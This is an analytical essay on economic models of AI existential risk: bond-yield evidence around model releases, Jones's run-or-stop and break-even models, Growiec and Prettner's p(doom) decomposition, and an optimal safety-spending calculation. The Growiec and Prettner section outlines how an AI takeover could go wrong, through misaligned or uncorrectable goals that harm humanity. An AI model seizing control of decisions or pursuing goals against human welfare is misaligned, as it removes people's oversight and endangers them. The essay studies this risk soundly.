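Participants in surveys and tournaments lose little by being wrong. Investors can lose a great deal, so economists have looked for their beliefs about AI in the prices of government bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, the returns lenders earn after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to bring either very fast growth or extinction. A standard formula shows why:

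*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (the extra return people want for waiting), *δ* is the hazard rate of extinction, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. The risk aversion coefficient, *γ*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Chow and colleagues include *δ* in *ρ* and write the last term differently, but the formula is the same.

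Someone lending $100 for a year will want roughly one percentage point more interest if there is a 1% chance that everyone will die before the loan is repaid. If the lender expects to be 5% richer next year, the repayment will also be less useful than the same money today, which adds about five points when *γ* is 1. When everyone thinks this way, people save less and try to borrow more, which raises the interest rate.

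In Chow and colleagues' example, impatience is 1% and *γ* is 1. Annual growth of 1% then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and 30% growth, their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%. The table applies the same assumptions to the Dallas chart.

| What investors expect | Growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The historical trend | 1.9% | 0 | 2.9% |
| The red line, with certainty | 7.9% | 0 | 8.9% |
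| The trend, until extinction | 1.9% | 6% | 8.9% |

The last two rows describe opposite futures but give the same interest rate, 8.9%. Someone who saw only that rate could not tell whether investors expected rapid growth or a high risk of extinction. The extinction risk in the table, 6% a year, means about an 80% chance that everyone dies within 26 years. The match between the two rates depends on *γ*. If *γ* were 2, growth would affect the rate twice as strongly, while the effect of extinction risk would stay the same.

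Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the argument. Earlier studies usually estimated real interest rates by subtracting a guess about future inflation from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, including US data since 1999 and British data since 1985, and added surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. They found that real rates tended to be higher when expected growth was higher, and that high rates were followed by faster growth. They also used unexpected bursts of valuable patents to argue that better growth prospects cause rates to rise. These results support the link at ordinary growth rates, but applying it to 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond the data.

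In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, by the time a 30-year bond pays out, everyone will be either dead or so rich that more money is useless. Because the payment would then be worthless, this lowers the bond's price by 10% and raises its annual yield by about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise the yield by 2.3 points. Low long-term rates are therefore reasonable evidence that investors don't consider such a future as likely as not, but many other influences on yields could hide the effect of a 10% chance.

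### Bond yields around model releases

Economists can look at how bond yields change when news arrives, which avoids having to explain the overall level of interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

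Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. If releases had no effect, the probability of movements as large as the real ones would be about 4% over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, after correcting for testing many bonds. With a 30-day window, the probability rose to 13%, which is not strong evidence. Another test, which allows for laboratories responding to each other's releases, gave weaker results.

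They also used Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts, to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. Forecasters expected artificial general intelligence sooner after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, where the random-date test gave probabilities of 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. Yields showed no clear movement around the other 13.

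The result also held in newer data. The version Andrews and Farboodi published through the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2025 used releases from 2023 and 2024. They later added releases from 2025, and yields again fell around the encouraging ones, although the estimate for that year is less precise because the sample is smaller.

Chow and colleagues' formula predicts that yields should rise when AI progresses faster than expected, so a fall is puzzling. The releases may have made investors expect slower growth, or consider extinction and extreme abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in a simple model, the average release would have to lower the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to 2.93 points, so the probability must have started at 2.93% a year or more. That amounts to at least a 54% chance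 over 26 years, which few investors can have believed in November 2022.

The prices of different bonds are another reason to think this explanation is incomplete. Extinction or unlimited abundance would make ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds equally worthless, so a change in the probability of either outcome should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio did change for longer-term bonds, so something else, perhaps expectations of lower inflation, must have contributed.

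### Why yields might fall on good news

Investors might expect faster growth and still accept lower interest rates. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca models an economy where automation mostly benefits people who own shares. People who depend on wages face a poorer or riskier future, so they want to hold safe bonds, which pushes yields down. In his main example, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the return on safe assets falls almost to zero.

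A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reached the opposite result with a different model. In it, each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. The two models differ in who gains from automation and how risky those gains are. Interest rates alone aren't enough to tell which model describes the real economy.

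*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, suggests that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi doubt this explanation because the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases. Another possibility is that AI enriches people who save most of their income, which would increase the supply of savings and lower interest rates.

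Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates all these explanations. He found that yields fell after companies released models they kept under their own control but rose after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If both kinds of release are news of technical progress, progress alone can't explain the fall. Investors may care about who will collect the profits, which would fit Maresca's more recent model.

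Interest rates could also stay low because fast growth brings new things to buy. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar is worth little to someone who will own ten identical cars, but it might be worth as much as ever if it could go towards a cure for ageing. Chow and colleagues accept that the prospect of growth need not raise rates in this case. The prospect of extinction still would, because people would not be alive to use the new products.

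### Bets that nobody can collect

The interest-rate argument assumes that people who expect extinction have a reason to act on that belief. An investor who thinks bond prices are too high can profit by selling borrowed bonds and buying them back after the price falls. If the yield on a 30-year bond rose from 2% to 3%, its price would fall by about 25%. But the investor profits only if other people become alarmed while there is still time to spend the money. If growth stays normal until everybody suddenly dies, as Yudkowsky expects, the investor never makes a profit.

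Someone who expects extinction could still borrow now and spend more. This makes sense for that person, but one household borrows too little to have more than a tiny effect on the interest rate. Tens of millions of people would have to do the same to raise it. Many of them can't borrow much, and others would hesitate to spend their retirement savings when extinction might not happen. Low rates may therefore show that most savers aren't preparing for extinction, even if some well-informed investors take it seriously.

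Share prices may not show whether investors expect abundance or extinction. Fast growth should raise profits and extinction would end them, but the higher interest rates that come with fast growth also make future profits less valuable today. Chow and colleagues therefore find that fast growth could raise or lower share prices. Andrews and Farboodi saw no consistent movement in the S&P 500 index, or in the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA, around the releases.

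Even if investors priced extinction correctly, bond yields would be too noisy to settle the dispute between the tournament's two groups. The experts' 3% chance by 2100 is about 0.04% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.005% a year. Replacing one estimate with the other would change the interest rate by less than 0.04 percentage points, and long-term yields often move by more than that in a day.

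## Putting extinction risk into a growth model

Long before they studied AI, economists accounted for extinction in the discount rate, the percentage by which each future year counts for less than the year before. One reason to discount the future is that people might not exist to enjoy it. Nicholas Stern relied on this reason in his review of the economics of climate change for the British government, published as a book in 2007, and put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) still set today's risk to match his figure.

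If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, as Stern assumes, the risk over a century is about 9.5%, so the wellbeing of people a century from now counts for 90.5% of what it would if survival were certain. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show that a constant extinction risk adds to the discount rate. For someone who already discounts at 1% a year out of impatience, Stern's figure raises the rate to 1.1%, and the value of a steady benefit that lasts forever falls from 100 times the annual benefit to about 91 times.

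This method treats extinction as a risk nobody can influence, so a higher risk only makes the future matter less. If Stern had assumed a risk of 1% a year, people a century from now would have counted 37% as much as people today, and his case for cutting emissions would have been weaker. Treating the risk as fixed is reasonable for an asteroid strike, which doesn't depend on decisions about emissions. But if building advanced AI creates the risk, the model should include it only in futures where people build advanced AI.

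### How long to run a dangerous machine

In the first model of *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) makes the extinction risk depend on how long a society chooses to run an AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, about five times the historical rate, and everyone dies with probability *δ* each year. Once people switch it off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and danger arrive at once. An imaginary social planner chooses how long the AI runs to maximize everyone's expected utility.

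Suppose the planner considers one more year. The cost is a probability *δ* of losing everyone's utility, *u*(*c*). The benefit is extra consumption of *g* × *c*, where *g* is the growth rate, and each extra unit adds *u*′(*c*) to utility. The planner continues as long as

*δ* × *u*(*c*) < *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*)

and stops when the two sides are equal. Dividing both by *δ* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives the stopping rule:

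*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, which Jones puts at about six for Americans today. The discount rate and the population size drop out because each scales the cost and the benefit equally.

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How long this takes depends on the risk aversion coefficient, *γ*. Utility rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit when *γ* is 1, but it does have an upper limit when *γ* is above 1.

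With logarithmic utility, and today's consumption set to 1, *v*(*c*) is 6 + log *c*. It reaches 10 when log *c* is 4, or when consumption has risen about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth a year, and the chance of surviving that long is about two in three. When *γ* is 2, *v*(*c*) is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

| *γ* | Years the AI runs | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
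|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts the AI, whatever the value of *γ*. At 10% growth, the planner starts the AI only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. If the planner does start it, *γ* determines when to stop it.

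Making the AI safer can increase the total risk of extinction, because the planner then runs it for longer. With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years under the rule, and the chance of extinction is 50%. If *γ* is 2 instead, the planner runs it for 11 years, and the chance is about 5%.

Jones writes that his values of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". He adds that either could plausibly be the true value, so a planner with logarithmic utility cannot tell whether to run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

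The model is also biased toward AI because it assumes that nothing else raises living standards. An online extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. In a case close to logarithmic utility, this cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. The extension also tests a six-month pause for safety research that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. The pause is worthwhile only when *γ* is low and either the planner is patient or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the other cases, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety.

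### The break-even risk

Jones's second model needs no estimate of the hazard. It asks how large a one-off risk of extinction would have to be for adopting AI to stop being worthwhile. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, but everyone might die on the day of adoption. The planner adopts AI if its expected utility, after allowing for that chance, is higher than the utility of going without. The two are equal when

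break-even risk = 1 − (utility without AI ÷ utility with AI)

When *γ* is 2, a year's utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so its ceiling is 7. Jones's discounting and mortality together make each future year count for 2% less than the one before, so a utility of 1 every year forever adds up to 1/0.02, or 50. The ceiling on total utility is 7 × 50, or 350. The shortfall, 1/*c*, starts at 1 a year and shrinks at rate *g* as people get richer, so it adds up to 1/(0.02 + *g*).

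| Future, with *γ* = 2 | Ceiling | Shortfall | Total utility | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 350 | 25 | 325 | – |
| AI, 10% growth | 350 | 8.3 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI, infinite consumption | 350 | 0 | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI, 10% growth, half the mortality | 466.7 | 8.7 | 458.0 | 29.0% |

Ordinary growth already achieves 93% of the ceiling. Infinite wealth can add only the remaining 7%, so the planner will not accept an extinction risk much above 7% to get it.

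Halving mortality raises the ceiling on total utility. If 0.5% of people die each year instead of 1%, the weight on future years falls by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, and a constant utility of 1 a year adds up to 66.7 instead of 50. Lower mortality and extinction risk are, in Jones's words, "in the same units" because both change how much life there is. Extra consumption only makes each year of life better, and each further increase adds less.

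| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Raising *γ* from 2 to 3 cuts the values in the first two columns by more than half, because people value extra consumption even less once they are comfortable. It barely changes the last column, because longer lives alone justify a risk of 25% (1 − 50/66.7) however high *γ* is.

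If *γ* is exactly 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1. Most estimates from people's actual choices are also above 1, but those choices involve modest changes in consumption, so they provide little evidence of how much people would value a 55-fold increase.

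Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the break-even risk. Jones repeats the infinite-consumption case with a much more patient planner. With *γ* at 2 and no change in mortality, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. If AI also halves mortality, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%. Births stay the same in this calculation, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner counts all the extra people. In Jones's second example, which has no permanent population growth, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

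The same method can replace the average-income test applied to the Dallas chart. That test counts extinction as an income of zero, and by that measure a 2.9% risk of extinction cancels the green line's gain. The table below uses Jones's utility formulas to compare the chart's two optimistic lines with its trend line in 2050, assuming that consumption grows at the same rate as income.

| Risk that cancels the gain over trend in 2050 | Average income | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
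|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green line ($117,600) | 2.9% | 0.45% | 0.28% | 0.17% |
| Red line ($500,000) | 77% | 19% | 6.9% | 2.7% |

For the green line, which shows a small boost from AI, valuing a year of life at six years' consumption cuts the tolerable risk to about a sixth, even with logarithmic utility. The choice of *γ* matters much more for the red line, which shows abundance, because most of the extra income goes to people who are already rich by today's standards.

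### Extinction that comes later

Jones's second model has only one day on which everyone might die. Growiec and Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, also consider later dates and gradually rising risks. They study transformative AI, meaning machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Four probabilities describe what might happen:

- *p*₁: transformative AI arrives.
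- *p*₂: it then takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃: its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
- *p*₄: its goals begin well, but it cannot correct them when they turn out to be wrong.

Disaster follows a takeover if the goals are wrong at the start or go wrong later:

*p*(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the first part is 12.5% and the second is 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. This total includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

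Growiec and Prettner describe five ways an AI takeover could end badly. The AI might put no value on human consumption. Its idea of human welfare might leave out something essential, such as fresh water, or include something lethal, such as a new drug. Its economic activity might have side effects that build up unnoticed. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it. Growiec and Prettner represent these possibilities by multiplying each future year's utility by the probability that people are still alive. That probability can drop to zero immediately or at a later date, or it can decline gradually.

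In their account, explosive growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would delay everything else. Their calculations therefore compare a takeover, with growth of up to 40% a year, to a world without one, where growth is 1.75%. The comparison omits a middle case from their own scenarios, in which people keep control of powerful AI and the economy still grows faster than before. A planner who thought that possible would accept less risk from a takeover than the figures below suggest.

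These figures assume a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% after a takeover.

| What the planner would accept | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 1.5 | *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction, if no sooner than | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Immediate extinction, with a probability of up to | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer the middle column. One passage of their paper gives the column's second figure as 0.0028%, but their table and discussion both give 0.28%. With *γ* still at 1.5, they also consider an AI whose goals might go fatally wrong after 50 years. If the immediate risk is 0.003%, the planner accepts a delayed risk of up to 1.2%. If the yearly hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts the risk.

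The fall from 45% to 0.28% is far steeper than anything in Jones's results, mainly because of how they set the value of life. They give zero utility to a bare minimum of consumption. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum, which would make it roughly one dollar a year. With *γ* at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. Using Jones's value with everything else unchanged raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

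This undermines their conclusion that a planner with realistic risk aversion would develop transformative AI only if it were almost completely safe. The result with logarithmic utility changes less, from 45% to 59%.

They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up every year to remove the danger. With logarithmic utility and a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5%. This is less drastic than it sounds because consumption would be growing by 30% a year, so people left with an eighth of it would be back at today's level in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner convert a similar share into $17.3 trillion a year for the United States, based on consumption in 2023. This figure is a poor guide to what people should spend now, because it applies the share to an economy that has had none of that growth.

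### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Jones assumes that the world is safe once the AI is off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a world that is already dangerous, for instance because of nuclear weapons. If technology stops advancing, that danger continues indefinitely. At Stern's 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is 63% over 1,000 years, and it approaches certainty over longer periods.

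Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage of technology before it reaches a safe one, and that the hazard during this stage is 0.5% a year. If the stage lasts 40 years, the total risk is about 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the total risk is about 10%. Faster progress can therefore lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous stage, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

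This argument works only if there is a safe stage, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest how growth could create one. In their model, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. When people are poor, extra consumption is valuable and the future is worth less, so the planner adopts dangerous technologies and accepts the risk. As people get richer, giving up consumption hurts less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar pattern for inequality.

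*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which discusses an earlier version of the model, interprets the sharp rise in research on alternative energy as a shift of this kind. This somewhat supports the idea that richer societies buy more safety, but people can see pollution and warming as they happen, while they would have to pay for protection against extinction without having seen one.

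In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, *γ* is 1.5, technology advances by 2% a year and today's hazard is 0.1%. The hazard rises for about 25 years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

The value of *γ* matters here too, because long-term survival is possible only if it is above 1. At 1 or below, extra consumption stays so attractive that the planner never spends enough on safety, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. A *γ* above 1 therefore makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner more hopeful about growth, although it makes Jones's planner cautious about AI.

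Their argument depends on all technologies speeding up together. They give a counterexample in which safety improves at a fixed pace regardless of other technologies, so speeding up the dangerous ones can reduce the chance of survival to zero. An AI boom could resemble this case if machines improve quickly while the research needed to control them still takes years.

The result also depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from living with a technology, getting through the dangerous period sooner helps. If it comes from the act of inventing something, as in Jones's AI model, each invention carries the same risk whether it comes early or late, so speed makes no difference and only stopping helps. The danger that a machine escapes control soon after people build it would be mostly of this second kind. If several risky inventions at once are more dangerous than the same inventions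 one after another, going faster increases the risk.

In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". They argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could be high. Faster growth increases both consumption and safety up to that rate, but beyond it there is again a trade-off between growth and survival. Jones's calculation could therefore still apply if AI raised growth to 10% or 30% a year and the safest rate were lower than that.

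Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because growth in their model lowers risk largely by leading governments to regulate strictly sooner. They assume that governments respond well to the danger, but they acknowledge that bad policy could reverse the result.

### Who decides, and for whom

Each of these models has a single planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, Carl Shulman objects that real policy on these risks does not come from one collective decision. Companies and countries compete, and each gets much of the benefit of its own AI while everyone shares the danger.

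Jones's formula shows how far private and public interests can diverge. When *γ* is 2, someone with average consumption gains by accepting up to a 14% risk of extinction if AI would multiply their consumption by 100, as it could for a company's founder. The limit is 1.5% if AI would raise their consumption by 10%, as it could for most of the public.

Growiec and Prettner think that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks. They suggest that calculations with *γ* at 1 or below partly reflect this willingness. Such calculations may describe what will happen better than they describe what should happen.

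People would disagree about whether to start the AI even if they all shared the gains equally. In Jones's first model, with *γ* at 2, someone with half the average consumption would want to start it at any yearly risk below 4%, while someone with twice the average would refuse at any risk above about 0.8%. For risks between those two levels, the planner's decision depends on whose consumption counts as typical.

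Another criticism is that Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, because each person faces the same 10% risk in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk. This matters most for his results on longer lives, where the 29% break-even risk comes from weighing ordinary deaths that AI might prevent against the deaths of everyone at once. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths would reject that weighting.

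Growiec and Prettner also draw on evolution to argue that individuals may reasonably take risks that humanity as a whole should not, because a family can survive the death of one member by having more children. They suggest using a higher discount rate to account for any extra aversion to extinction, but for an immediate risk, a higher rate has the opposite effect. In their results with *γ* at 1.5 and growth of 30%, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 3% increases the acceptable risk from 0.08% to 0.28%.

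### Why the probability has to come from elsewhere

A break-even risk is useful only when compared with an estimate of the actual risk. The closest estimate in the surveys comes from a question that asked AI researchers to assume machines will eventually do every task better than people. Their median answer was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. With 10% growth and *γ* at 2, Jones's break-even risk is 4.9%, so someone who accepted the median would be almost indifferent between accepting and rejecting AI. With *γ* at 3, they would reject it, but if AI also halved mortality, they would accept it at either value of *γ*. The models show which assumptions matter most to this decision, but they can't establish whether 5% is right.

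The estimate also has to cover the same situation as the model. Jones's break-even risk applies when a society already has a powerful AI and is deciding whether to use it. Forecasts for the whole century include futures in which no such AI exists, which makes the danger look smaller.

Growiec and Prettner's illustrative numbers show how large the difference can be. To match the superforecasters' 0.38%, they assume a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 10% chance that it then takes over, and a 10% chance for each of the two ways its goals could be wrong. Raising the chance of arrival to 100% and the chance of a takeover to 80% gives 15%, which is within the range Elon Musk has mentioned. The chances of wrong goals stay the same, so the chance of disaster after a takeover is 19% in both cases. Someone deciding whether to hand control to the AI should compare that 19% with the break-even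 risk, even if their forecast for the century is only 0.38%.

Growiec and Prettner chose these numbers themselves and warn readers not to attribute them to the forecasters. As far as they know, nobody has yet asked experts to estimate the four probabilities separately.

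## Working out how much to spend on reducing the risk

A break-even risk helps a government decide whether to accept AI at all. If companies will build it anyway, the government has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates an answer by assuming a 1% risk, a benchmark he chose because estimates vary so much. He writes that the question first seemed too open-ended for standard economics, and that Covid-19 gave him a way to approach it.

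### The comparison with Covid-19

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones argues that it could be worth spending a similar amount to reduce the risk from AI, which many experts think is at least as large.

He doesn't want to rely on the analogy, because the pandemic was short and there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model, he and two colleagues found that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%.

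The 0.3% also doesn't measure the benefit of the precautions, because it counts people who died despite them rather than the deaths they prevented. The GDP loss was about $3,400 per person. At the usual $10 million per life, that was worth paying if the precautions lowered the death rate by at least 0.034 percentage points, or about 115,000 American lives. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI safety spending.

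The claim that the AI risk is "at least this large" also depends on the period. Jones's March 2025 draft refers to the next decade, and his published chapter to "the next decade or two". His slides support the claim with the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. If that risk were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 0.5% per decade, which is above 0.3% but half of Jones's benchmark.

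### Three numbers multiplied together

Jones's rule for the best level of spending is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to safety, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The elasticity *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

Jones makes a rough estimate using low values. An elasticity of 0.01 means that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times average consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the elasticity (0.01), the risk (1%) and this ratio (180) gives 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of GDP could be justified.

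The full calculation is harder because the risk and the elasticity both change as spending rises. In Jones's baseline, the danger arrives once, after ten years, and people spend the same share of GDP every year until then. Spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a total of one year's GDP would halve this removable part, leaving an overall risk of 0.75%, and each further year's GDP would halve the removable part again. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP each year, which lowers the overall risk to 0.67%.

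The table shows how the optimum moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Optimal spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1% risk | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
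| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective ways of reducing the risk can lower optimal spending as well as raise it, because less money is then needed to remove most of the removable risk. Jones stresses that optimal spending stays above 5% of GDP in all the variations he charts, but those variations don't include the cases where it falls to zero. Optimal spending is 5.9% of GDP if a fifth of the risk can be removed, but zero if less than about an eighth can be.

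### When the answer is zero

Spending should be zero if even the first dollar costs more than it achieves. Suppose people spend a small share *s* of GDP each year for *T* years. If a year's GDP removes a fraction *ξ* of the removable risk, they remove a fraction of roughly *ξ* × *T* × *s*. The removable risk is *φ* × *δ*, where *φ* is the removable share, and removing all of it would be worth *φ* × *δ* × *V*. Jones sets this benefit against a cost of *s*, which cancels, so he gets zero spending when

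*ξ* × *T* × *φ* × *δ* × *V* < 1

A 40-year-old American will have about 30 years left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers *V* from 180 to about 120. The baseline values then give 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 120 × *δ*, or 300 × *δ*. At a risk of 1%, this equals 3, which is above the threshold of 1. It falls to the threshold at a risk of one in 300, or about 0.33%.

The approximation understates how much the first dollars of spending reduce the risk. Under Jones's exact formula, the break-even risk is about 0.24%. The Covid-19 figure of 0.3% lies between that and the approximation's higher break-even risk. For a risk of that size, optimal spending is therefore zero under the approximation but about 2.7% of GDP a year under the exact formula.

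### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The supposed optimum, spending 15.8% of consumption, costs more than twice what the reduction in risk is worth. For someone with the average consumption Jones uses, $56,000 a year, it amounts to about $8,800 a year, or $88,000 over the decade. That spending lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

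The units appear to be mismatched. Jones's condition counts the safety that ten years of spending would buy, which is why it contains *T*, but sets this against only one year of lost consumption. His introduction instead takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to remove the whole 1% risk and spreads it over 10 to 20 years, which comes to 5 to 10% of income a year. The model's recommended share is higher, even though the spending would remove only a third of the risk.

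Counting the spending in all ten years raises the break-even risk tenfold, to about 2.4%. Each baseline result then applies to a risk ten times as large, so the 8.3% that Jones reports for a 0.5% risk becomes the result for a 5% risk. The table shows both versions of the calculation for several levels of risk. Its first two rows use the forecasting tournament's estimates, spread evenly over the years to 2100.

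| Risk over ten years | Jones's formula | Charging for all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4% (the tournament's AI experts) | 6% | 0 |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Safety spending can still be worthwhile after the correction. The baseline includes only American lives, although a safer AI would protect everyone. Including the rest of the world, with each life valued at just $1 million, would more than triple the benefit and make some spending worthwhile again at a 1% risk. Including one future generation would also make some spending worthwhile at that risk.

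A smaller budget can also be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk. Jones ended an August 2025 presentation by saying that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years that is roughly $2,900 per American, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. At the effectiveness assumed in the baseline, it would lower the risk by only about 0.012 points. The spending would therefore have to be about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes, which is possible if the first research projects are the most productive.

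### What the simulations establish

Because his inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the calculation 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99%. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrived from 5 to 20 years. Within each range, every value was equally likely.

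| | Risk of 0 to 2% | Risk of 0 to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean optimal spending, share of GDP | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which the optimum is zero | 33.1% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 86.5% |

These runs contain the same mismatch between costs and benefits. If they counted the cost of every year of spending, the share of runs in which it is best to spend nothing would rise to roughly 85% with the narrower range of risks and about half with the wider one. Jones's published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases, and Stanford GSB repeated the average of just over 8% in January 2026.

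Even with the costs corrected, the percentages wouldn't be real-world probabilities, because Jones estimated none of the ranges from data. Widening the range of risks from 2% to 10% more than doubles the mean, and no observation determines which range is better. A third of the runs give zero because the ranges include many low risks and weak remedies, so different ranges would have produced a different share.

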